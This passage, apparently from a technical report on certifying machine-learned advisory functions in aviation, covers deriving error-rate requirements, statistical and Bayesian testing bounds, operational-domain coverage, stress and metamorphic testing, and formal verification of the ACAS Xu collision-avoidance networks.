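Engineers can also work backwards through the calculation to find how accurate a model must be. In the first altitude example, dividing 10⁻⁵ by the other three factors gives a maximum error rate of 1 in 300. Fenn and colleagues noted in 2023 that engineers had no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for learned components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proposes a way to derive the requirements for such a component.

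Pai's example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A neural network looks for No Entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system alerts the crew if the aircraft is approaching one. The full system can also apply the brakes, but Pai considers only the alert.

According to Pai, a frozen network can have a probability of failure even though its outputs are repeatable, because chance determines which images it receives. If the network misses every sign in low sun and finds all the others, and 2% of the images that contain signs have low sun, its probability of failure is 2%.

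The calculation starts from the safety assessment, which classes a missing alert as minor and allows a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. From this, a fault tree (a diagram of how failures combine) allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the system missing a sign. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets an average of two such signs per flight, which gives a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi.

The next step is to find how many chances the network has to detect a sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft travels about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. Since the maximum detection distance is 85 metres, this leaves about 19 metres, or just over a second, to detect the sign. The network processes 12 images in that time, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them.

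The system therefore misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If *p* is the probability of a miss in each image, and the images are independent, then

P(system misses the sign) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result meets the target exactly when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in 1 image out of 10 would thus produce a system that misses about 1 sign in 20,000.

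Developers can only estimate *p* from test images, so Pai also calculates how many they need. The true miss rate should be within 0.012 of the measured rate, which is half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and the chance of a larger difference should be at most 1 in 1,000. A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

number of images ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393.

These images must be independent, so 12 consecutive frames from one taxi do not count as 12 samples. Pai calls the bound pessimistic, and other methods may require fewer images.

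The main weakness is the assumption that misses are independent. Suppose glare hides the sign in all 12 images on 1% of taxis, and the network misses about 9% of images on the rest. The network still meets the 10% requirement overall, but the system misses at least 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the target.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that engineers can still assume independence when setting requirements, as long as they do not assume it when verifying them. This is reasonable if they also test the complete system against the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ using realistic image sequences, since the glare example shows that meeting the limit for single images is not enough. Pai also leaves out false alerts, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic.

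The method would need some changes for a soft function such as the diversion list, which has no single correct answer. Developers would first have to define which recommendations are unacceptable, such as any airport where the aircraft could not land safely. The diversion program may also produce only one list before the crew decide, so later lists could not compensate for an error.

### The claim that a function only advises

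The FAA requires TCAS software that could cause a missing or incorrect advisory to meet level B, although developers may argue that an advisory function is low-risk because someone else makes the decision. Maggard reports that applicants, and some of the FAA's own certification offices, have classed an unannounced loss of TCAS as minor or even as having no safety effect. The FAA considers this wrong because the loss can lead to a missing advisory.

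Controllers keep aircraft apart, and pilots are responsible for looking out for other traffic. Because of these other protections against a collision, the FAA allows missing and incorrect advisories at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of the usual 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure condition. It still classifies the failures as hazardous. Both protections can work without TCAS, so the allowance does not depend on pilots checking its advice.

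Pilots are supposed to follow a resolution advisory promptly. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a delayed or reluctant response could greatly reduce or remove the protection TCAS provides. A manufacturer cannot expect pilots to obey at once and also to catch mistakes. Training pilots to be more sceptical might help them reject wrong advice, but it might also lead them to reject more good advice, and the hazard-rate formula does not include the harm from that.

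The argument is stronger when the recipient has enough time, information and skill to check. In Pai's example, pilots are already looking for No Entry signs and the alert is extra protection in case they are distracted, which partly explains its low severity class. A crew choosing a diversion airport may have several minutes and can compare runway lengths on their charts. They would find it much harder to check a ranking that combines the chances of fog at four airports, especially if their only forecast is the one the program used.

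If the recipient is another program, it will follow all wrong advice that its own checks do not reject. In the altitude example, a planner with no checks would raise the hazard rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per hour. If its developers add checks that reject 90% of the wrong suggestions, such as those above the aircraft's maximum altitude, the calculated rate falls to 10⁻⁵, which meets the target for a major failure condition. But the checks catch only the kinds of error that the developers anticipated. The remaining errors may be more dangerous than average, in which case a 1 in 100 chance of harm would be an underestimate.

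## Testing by sampling and by searching for failures

Developers can use a safety analysis to work out an acceptable error rate for an adviser. For the altitude program, the limit was 1 bad suggestion in 300, or 1 in 1,000 if crews follow all the bad ones. Testers can check such a limit by sampling, which means running the program on cases drawn at random from the conditions it will operate in and counting the errors. They can also search for failures by directing the tests towards cases that are likely to go wrong.

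### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a program gives an unacceptable answer with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence *C* that the error rate is below *p* need a test that a program with that error rate would pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

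*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 10⁻³ requires 2,995 trials without a failure. When the error rate *p* is small, the required number of trials at this confidence level is roughly 3/*p*. The same rule gives the number of failure-free hours needed when *p* is a rate of failures per hour.

| Severity class | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
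|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 1,000 years |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread the figure as a 95% probability that the program meets the limit.

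A good program can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit, it has a 37% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without an error. Testers can allow for one failure by planning about 4,740 trials, but they have to decide this in advance. If they stop to repair the program, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

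### The case against testing for very low failure rates

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that these numbers are far out of reach for the most critical software. Their example is a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a 10-hour mission. At that rate, its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

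They also examined reliability growth models, which use the record of past repairs to predict how reliable the corrected program will be. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also considered other evidence, including redundancy and good engineering practice. They concluded that even all the evidence combined would often fall short by several orders of magnitude.

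In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that some engineers cite their argument to defend approving software without any figure for its reliability. They had wanted regulators to admit how limited their confidence was and, if necessary, to set less demanding targets or keep a system out of service. They also deny having set a numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

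Advisory functions often need much less test time because crews rarely need them. Assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system with one input a day needs 1.3 years, and one with one input a month needs 16 days.

The diversion program is such a case. Suppose an aircraft loses an engine once in 100,000 flight hours, and every bad list leads to a hazardous failure condition. The target of 10⁻⁷ per hour then allows 1 bad list in 100, because 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷. Testers need only 299 trials without a failure.

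Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than running the program. If captains spend an hour on each case, as before, 299 cases take 299 hours, which is practical. The altitude program gives a suggestion every hour, so the limits on its errors are tighter. If its errors were hazardous, the limit of 1 in 30,000 would require about 90,000 trials. At the same pace, captains would need about 90,000 hours to judge them, or about 50 working years.

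### Using evidence from before the test

The trial-count formula does not use what engineers already know about the program. Bayesian methods express that knowledge as a "prior", a probability distribution for the failure rate before the test. If the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the conclusion too optimistic.

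Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit this statement, the one that gives the least favourable result. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

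Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. The classical formula requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers do. The requirement falls to 69 million miles for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than humans, and rises to 476 million for one who is only 10% confident of that.

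If the diversion program has a limit of 10⁻³ and a goal of 10⁻⁵, the formula requires about 750 trials when the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the program meets the goal, and about 5,200 when the assessor is 10% confident. Without a prior, the requirement is 2,995 trials.

The assessor has to justify the 90%. In a car, the justification might come from a simple safety system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. In the diversion program, a conventional filter that removes airports with short runways could serve the same purpose, but it would justify confidence only about the errors it catches.

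The advantage also disappears quickly once an accident occurs during testing. In another of their examples, with one fatal accident, the classical method requires 243 million miles and the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 3.9 billion.

### Assumptions that advice can break

The formula assumes that trials are independent. If the diversion program refreshes its list every second, 100 half-hour diversions produce 180,000 lists, but lists from the same flight share the same weather and airports. Counting each flight as one trial gives a limit of about 3%, while counting every list gives 1 in 60,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a separate unknown.

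Test conditions must also match those in service, including their proportions. In the earlier altitude example, 10% of suggestions came in hard situations, where the error rate had to fall to about 0.19%. A random sample of 3,000 suggestions would contain about 300 from hard situations, and even if all 300 passed, testers could conclude only that the error rate in those situations was below 1%. Showing that it was below 0.19% would take about 1,600 hard cases without an error, so it makes sense to sample hard and routine situations separately.

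Advice makes it harder to match test conditions to operating conditions because it changes the operating conditions. Crews who follow an altitude program may fly higher than crews did before and meet winds that are rare in the old records. A test on those records therefore covers the conditions crews met without the program.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test evidence for a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version needs. If one version of a car has completed the 69 million miles and engineers are 99% confident that the next version is no worse, the next version needs another 19 million miles. If they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the first version needed. A team that retrains its diversion model every few months could therefore spend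 most of its time testing.

Finally, testers need a reliable oracle. If captains wrongly reject 1 good list in 100, a perfect program will appear to fail about 30 times in 3,000 trials. If captains overlook a fifth of the bad lists at random, the true error rate could be a quarter higher than the one the testers claim. If captains miss the same errors the program makes, for example because both rely on the same faulty forecast, more trials will not reveal those errors.

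Records from service can also mislead if they lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log records only that a failure occurred, an assessor has to guess which kind it was. Salako and Muhammad found that even guesses meant to be cautious can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log for the diversion program should therefore record whether the program failed by producing no list or by producing a bad one.

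When the monitor stops the car, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop, using data recorded beforehand and a model of how other people would have behaved. Salako and Muhammad do not account for errors in that model in their calculation.

### Describing and covering the operating conditions

To draw a fair sample, testers need a description of the conditions in service, which the ODD is meant to provide. EASA does not prescribe how to write an ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) proposes tables that trace each parameter of the learned component back to the conditions of the whole system. Experts can usually fill in the range of each parameter, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues,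 2026) describes many relations between parameters as almost impossible to define beforehand, especially those that depend on the weather.

They therefore derive the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition becomes the centre of a smooth bump, which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. To find how strongly a new condition belongs to the ODD, the method combines the bumps:

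membership = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ)

If two records contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the others almost nothing, membership is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition is inside the ODD if its membership exceeds a threshold. If a bump reaches a condition that engineers know to be outside, the method shrinks the bump. An ODD made this way omits conditions missing from the records, so a diversion program with few records from winter nights might have to exclude most winter nights.

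EASA's guidance also asks applicants to show that the test data covers the whole ODD. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) make this coverage countable by dividing each parameter into intervals, or bins, and requiring at least one test in every relevant combination of bins.

Their example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values). This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

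They first merged all the values of the previous advice into one bin and did the same for the other aircraft's vertical speed, which was constant in their scenarios, leaving 192,000 combinations. They then removed those in which a collision was physically impossible. At a maximum of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can change its altitude by about 530 feet in 10 seconds, so one that starts 1,200 feet from the other aircraft's altitude cannot get close in that time. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were already separating vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

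Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%. The researchers had not designed the simulations for coverage, and the method lists every missing combination so that testers can add it. The result still shows that a large number of tests may cover only a small share of the combinations.

Stefani and colleagues say their reductions keep all safety-relevant combinations, but tests that leave out separating aircraft would miss a wrong instruction that turns one aircraft back towards the other. Merging the values of the previous advice could also hide errors in the sequence of advice, because the previous advice affects what the system recommends next.

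A covered bin is also weak evidence, because one test can cover it whether or not the advice was right. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient. Coverage counts rare and common conditions equally, so a set of tests that covers every bin once is a poor sample for estimating a failure rate.

The diversion program would be much harder to cover, since ten bins for each of its 20 inputs give 10²⁰ combinations. Grouping parameters and removing impossible combinations would help, but Stefani and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a problem of that size. They also exclude categories with no natural order, such as airport identity.

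### Generalisation bounds

Learning theory offers a guarantee that does not depend on filling bins. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can perform on new inputs than on its training data, provided that both come from the same conditions. A simple version says that, with 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln *H* + ln 20) / 2*n*]

where *n* is the number of training examples and *H* is the number of different models that training could have produced. The bound must hold for all of them, because nobody knows in advance which one training will select.

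Suppose the diversion model has 10,000 weights of 32 bits each. Then *H* is 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ and ln *H* is about 222,000. With 5,000 past diversions, the last term is about 4.7, so the bound only limits the error rate to 470 percentage points above the training error, which is true of every model and therefore useless. Reducing the term to one percentage point would take about 1.1 billion diversions.

A separate test set avoids most of this. If the team trains one model and then tests it on 5,000 new cases, ln *H* disappears and the term falls to 1.7 percentage points. But the team must not use the test set to choose between models. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that evaluating several models on it can invalidate the guarantee unless the team controls this carefully. Suppose a team tries 20 models that are all exactly at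 the limit of 10⁻³. Each has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 trials, and if the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one model will pass.

Researchers have developed tighter bounds, and the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) tried several of them on three aviation applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis ran the two-year project for EASA.

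In the *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues found that some bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. They also noted that some measures based on the size of the weights get worse as a model generalises better.

The project had similar difficulty with data. It identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, but no method it tried could isolate even some of them, and all the results needed expert interpretation. Two techniques for handling unbalanced data did not clearly improve generalisation on ACAS Xu.

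Galibert and colleagues also describe a large gap between experimental results and real use. A team may report 95% accuracy without showing how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. For the altitude program, errors in hard situations accounted for almost all the hazard, so two models with the same accuracy could differ greatly in safety.

When nobody can list the right answers beforehand, Galibert and colleagues suggest judging the outputs afterwards as acceptable or incorrect, either by human review or with automatic measures. This suits the diversion list well, but they say such methods give less confidence than statistical or formal ones and may be best for functions of low criticality.

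### Searching for the most likely failure

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If a program fails once in 100,000 cases, testers will need to run 100,000 cases on average to see one failure. Adaptive stress testing finds failures sooner by learning which combinations of events lead to them. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test collision avoidance systems.

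The method starts with a simulator of the system and its surroundings, such as two aircraft and their pilots. The testers define a failure, for example a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then list the disturbances that can occur at each step, such as a pilot's late response or a sudden climb by the other aircraft, and give each a probability.

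A second program, the searcher, chooses the disturbances. It uses reinforcement learning to find sequences that earn a high reward, which has three parts:

- a large bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if it does not, which is smaller the closer the aircraft came to each other
- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance

The penalty guides the searcher towards failures before it has found one. The logarithms steer it towards likely events rather than unlikely ones. Suppose a late response (probability 0.1) and a sudden climb (0.05) together cause a near collision. Their logarithms add up to ln 0.1 + ln 0.05 = −5.3. Another path to a near collision needs three violent gusts with a probability of 0.01 each, which gives −13.8. The higher total steers the searcher towards the first path, which is 5,000 times more likely.

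Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II. The search controlled only the simulator's random events and required no knowledge of the prototype's inner workings. It found near collisions with one intruding aircraft and with several. It was better than plain random simulation at finding near collisions and at finding likely ones.

Some of the failures that such a search finds are collisions that no advice could have prevented. In 2018, Lee and colleagues dealt with this by running two simulators side by side, one with the ACAS X prototype and one with TCAS. They searched for encounters in which the prototype failed and TCAS succeeded, and found some.

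This comparison could be particularly useful for soft functions. Testers could run the diversion program beside a simple rule, such as choosing the nearest airport with a long enough runway and open weather. The searcher would vary the fog, the wind, the fuel readings and the crew's choice from the list, looking for flights that end below the minimum fuel reserve with the program but not with the rule. Testers would not have to decide which order of airports was correct, because they could compare how the flights ended to see which advice had served the crew better in those circumstances. A single bad outcome could still be bad luck, so they would have to check whether the program's choice was reasonable given the information it had at the time.

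### Metamorphic tests

Testers can also find errors without knowing the correct output for any input. In a metamorphic test, they run the program on an input, run it again on a changed version of that input, and check whether the output changes as it should. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed the idea in 1998.

| Change to the case | What should happen to the list |
|---|---|
| The forecast for airport A gets worse, and nothing else changes | A does not move up |
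| The program receives the same four airports in a different order | The ranking stays the same |
| Airport B's runway becomes too short | B disappears |
| A fifth airport appears that the aircraft cannot use | The other four keep their order |
| The aircraft has more fuel | No airport drops out for being too far away |

Computers can check these relations automatically. With 1,000 recorded diversions and 12 changes to each, testers get 12,000 tests that no captain has to judge. In 2018, Yuchi Tian, Kexin Pei and colleagues used the same approach on neural networks that steer cars. They added rain, fog and blur to pictures of roads, changes that should hardly affect the steering angle, and found thousands of cases in which the networks behaved wrongly.

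The relations have to be true. Worse weather at A often comes with worse weather at a neighbouring airport, so testers must change one forecast and keep the other fixed, even if the combination is unusual. If the program samples at random, A may move up by chance, so testers have to compare repeated runs of each case.

A program can satisfy a relation and still give bad advice. In the three-neuron network described earlier, all the weights are positive, so a shorter runway never raises an airport's score. The network passes every test of that relation, yet it gave its highest score to an airport with too short a runway. The third relation in the table would expose this error, because the airport stays on the list after its runway becomes too short. Testers can therefore miss an error if they haven't thought of the relation that exposes it.

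### What a search cannot establish

A search is designed to find failures, so finding 20 in 10,000 runs does not mean the program's failure rate is 0.2%. The number found depends on how good the search is as well as on how good the program is.

Testers can estimate the failure rate in service if they know exactly how the mix of cases in their test differs from the mix in service. Suppose a program makes 10% of its suggestions in hard situations in service, but 90% of the test cases are hard. It fails in 18 of 9,000 hard cases (0.2%) and in 1 of 1,000 routine ones (0.1%). Weighting these rates by the proportions in service gives an estimated failure rate of 0.1 × 0.2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.11%, compared with 0.19% without weighting. Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual cases. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically require a validated simulation model or other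 detailed information, since wrong proportions give a wrong rate.

A search can miss failures, so finding none does not prove that none exist. The search may stop too early, or it may keep returning to variations of one failure and miss another. It can use only the disturbances that testers include, so if they leave out frozen sensors, it will never find a failure caused by one. Ruling out failures throughout a region of inputs requires a mathematical proof.

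### From the simulator to the aircraft

Cheap computing has made very large tests possible. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo's self-driving cars had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made long tests easier to run, so doubts about the test equipment and the oracle mattered more.

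Those doubts limit how much confidence any number of simulated runs can justify. Suppose engineers are 98% confident that their simulator represents everything that affects the advice. If it leaves something out, runs without a failure may be no evidence that the advice is safe. Without other evidence, then, even a billion such runs cannot justify more than 98% confidence in the advice.

Searching for failures makes simulator errors more troublesome, because a search algorithm rewarded for finding failures will exploit unrealistic behaviour, such as a simulated aircraft that climbs faster than a real one could. Testers can recognise these false failures by examining them, but they have no similar way to notice a real failure that the simulator cannot produce. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX, for example, left out the alarms that pilots faced on the accident flights.

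On the aircraft, a network may run on a different computer as well as in different surroundings. Cima and colleagues say that developers may have to compress or convert a network to move it from the development computer to the aircraft's, and that they must make sure it keeps its tested performance. Developers can check this by running the same cases on both computers.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to estimate how likely a safety result is to hold in a new environment. They first use data to estimate a range for how often a vision system makes each kind of error. From these ranges they calculate a minimum probability that the whole system stays safe. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the same ranges. The result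 might be a 90% chance that the system has at least a 99% probability of staying safe in the new environment. So far they have tested the method only on a simulated route-following task and a standard exercise in which a car has to climb a hill.

Developers can also record an adviser's advice on real flights without showing it to the crew. The inputs are then real, but developers can't observe what would have happened if the crew had followed the advice. For the altitude program, about 900 well-separated suggestions would be enough to test the limit of 1 in 300, and a few aircraft could supply them within months. The diversion program would need 299 real engine failures, which would take about 30 million flight hours, or ten years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Most of the evidence for the diversion program therefore has to come from simulation.

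## Mathematical proof about neural networks

Tests leave gaps between the inputs that testers try. Verification tools for neural networks can close these gaps within a region that engineers specify. A tool takes a frozen network *f*, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to establish that

for every input *x* in the region, *f*(*x*) satisfies the property.

The tool searches the region for an input whose output breaks the property. If it finds one, engineers can run that counterexample through the network themselves. If it shows that there is none, the property holds throughout the region, even for inputs that nobody has tested. The tool may also run out of time before reaching either result.

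In the three-neuron network described earlier, two tests did not reveal that an airport with too short a runway could outscore a good one. If engineers used a tool to check whether any airport with a negative *s* can score above 6, it would return a case such as *s* = −0.5 and *t* = 3.

### A small network by hand

Suppose the diversion program contains a small network that gives each airport a penalty for crosswind. Its input *w* is the crosswind in tens of knots, positive from the right and negative from the left:

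- neuron 1 = max(0, *w*)
- neuron 2 = max(0, −*w*)
- penalty = neuron 1 + neuron 2

Engineers call this kind of neuron a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It is "on" when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. The property to prove is that the penalty never exceeds 3 in any crosswind up to 20 knots, that is, for every *w* from −2 to 2.

The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron in turn. Both neurons lie between 0 and 2, so the penalty lies between 0 and 4. These interval bounds are sound, meaning the penalty cannot fall outside them, but they are too loose to prove the property. A penalty of 4 would require a 20-knot wind from both sides at once. The method cannot rule out this impossible case because it ignores how the two neurons are related.

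Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Possible values of *w* | Penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Above 0, up to 2 | *w* | 2 |
| Off | On | From −2 to just below 0 | −*w* | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | On | None | – | – |

The penalty never exceeds 2, so the property holds. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which computers handle easily, but each extra neuron can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

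Practical tools avoid most of the cases by using tighter bounds. Between −2 and 2, max(0, *w*) never rises above the straight line (*w* + 2)/2, and max(0, −*w*) never rises above (2 − *w*)/2. Adding the two lines gives

(*w* + 2)/2 + (2 − *w*)/2 = 2.

The wind cancels out, which proves that the penalty is at most 2 without any splitting. In larger networks these bounds are often still too loose, so the tools split some neurons or input ranges and recalculate the bounds.

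### The ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have tried many of these methods on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, which recommends turns. Its developers calculated the expected cost of each possible advisory in millions of situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that the latest versions of one flight management computer have only 512 megabytes of memory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes neural networks that approximate the table and performed as well as it did in simulation. An array of 45 of these networks needs less than 3 megabytes.

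ACAS Xu has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the drone's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude
- the previous advisory

The developers limited the last two inputs to nine and five values, respectively, and trained a network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs, has 300 ReLUs in six layers, and produces a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system recommends the advisory with the lowest score.

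Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, to check ten properties of these networks. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear constraints. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input sum and another for its output, and temporarily allows values that break the ReLU's rule relating the two. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only if a violation remains after five corrections. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds on the variables often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

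| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
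| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Reluplex also proved the remaining three properties, each on a single network. The 35 failures were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The failure of the last property in the table exposed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

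The 41 proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total. Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, meaning that the advisory stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of a chosen input. For one chosen input, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1.

Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, so its proofs could in principle contain rounding errors. Its successor, Marabou, can produce a certificate for each proof, which a separate program checks step by step. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) say in *Marabou 2.0* that certificates do not yet work with all of the tool's features. Marabou also handles more types of network than Reluplex and recalculates linear bounds every time it splits a case.

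### Proved properties and agreement with the table

A network can satisfy all ten properties and still differ from the table it is supposed to copy. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). The networks gave the same advisory as the table in 92% to 99% of the situations where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of the situations where it was a turn. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one, but the comparison does not separate them from the dangerous ones.

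Boniol and colleagues also report that four of the ten properties fail on at least some of the tables. This does not contradict the Reluplex proofs, because two of the four concern scores, which the new version of the tables leaves out, and Katz and colleagues had checked the other two on only one network each. The failures still raise the question of whether the table or the written property defines correct behaviour.

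Engineers may not need a neural network for a function that copies a finite table. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisory, although the diagrams cannot yet handle several intruders because they omit the scores. Christensen and colleagues instead keep a network and add a small table of the cases it gets wrong. On simplified versions of ACAS X, the combination matches the original at every point in the table. This does not guarantee the right advisory between those points. Neither method would work for the diversion program, which has no complete table to copy.

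### What solvers can handle in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verification tools on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part on 25 groups of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 30 groups containing 3,618 problems.

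The 2026 organisers allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, some of which originally took days. The ACAS Xu networks now also appear outside research. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a worked example for users of its commercial software, and it uses the tool that won the 2026 competition.

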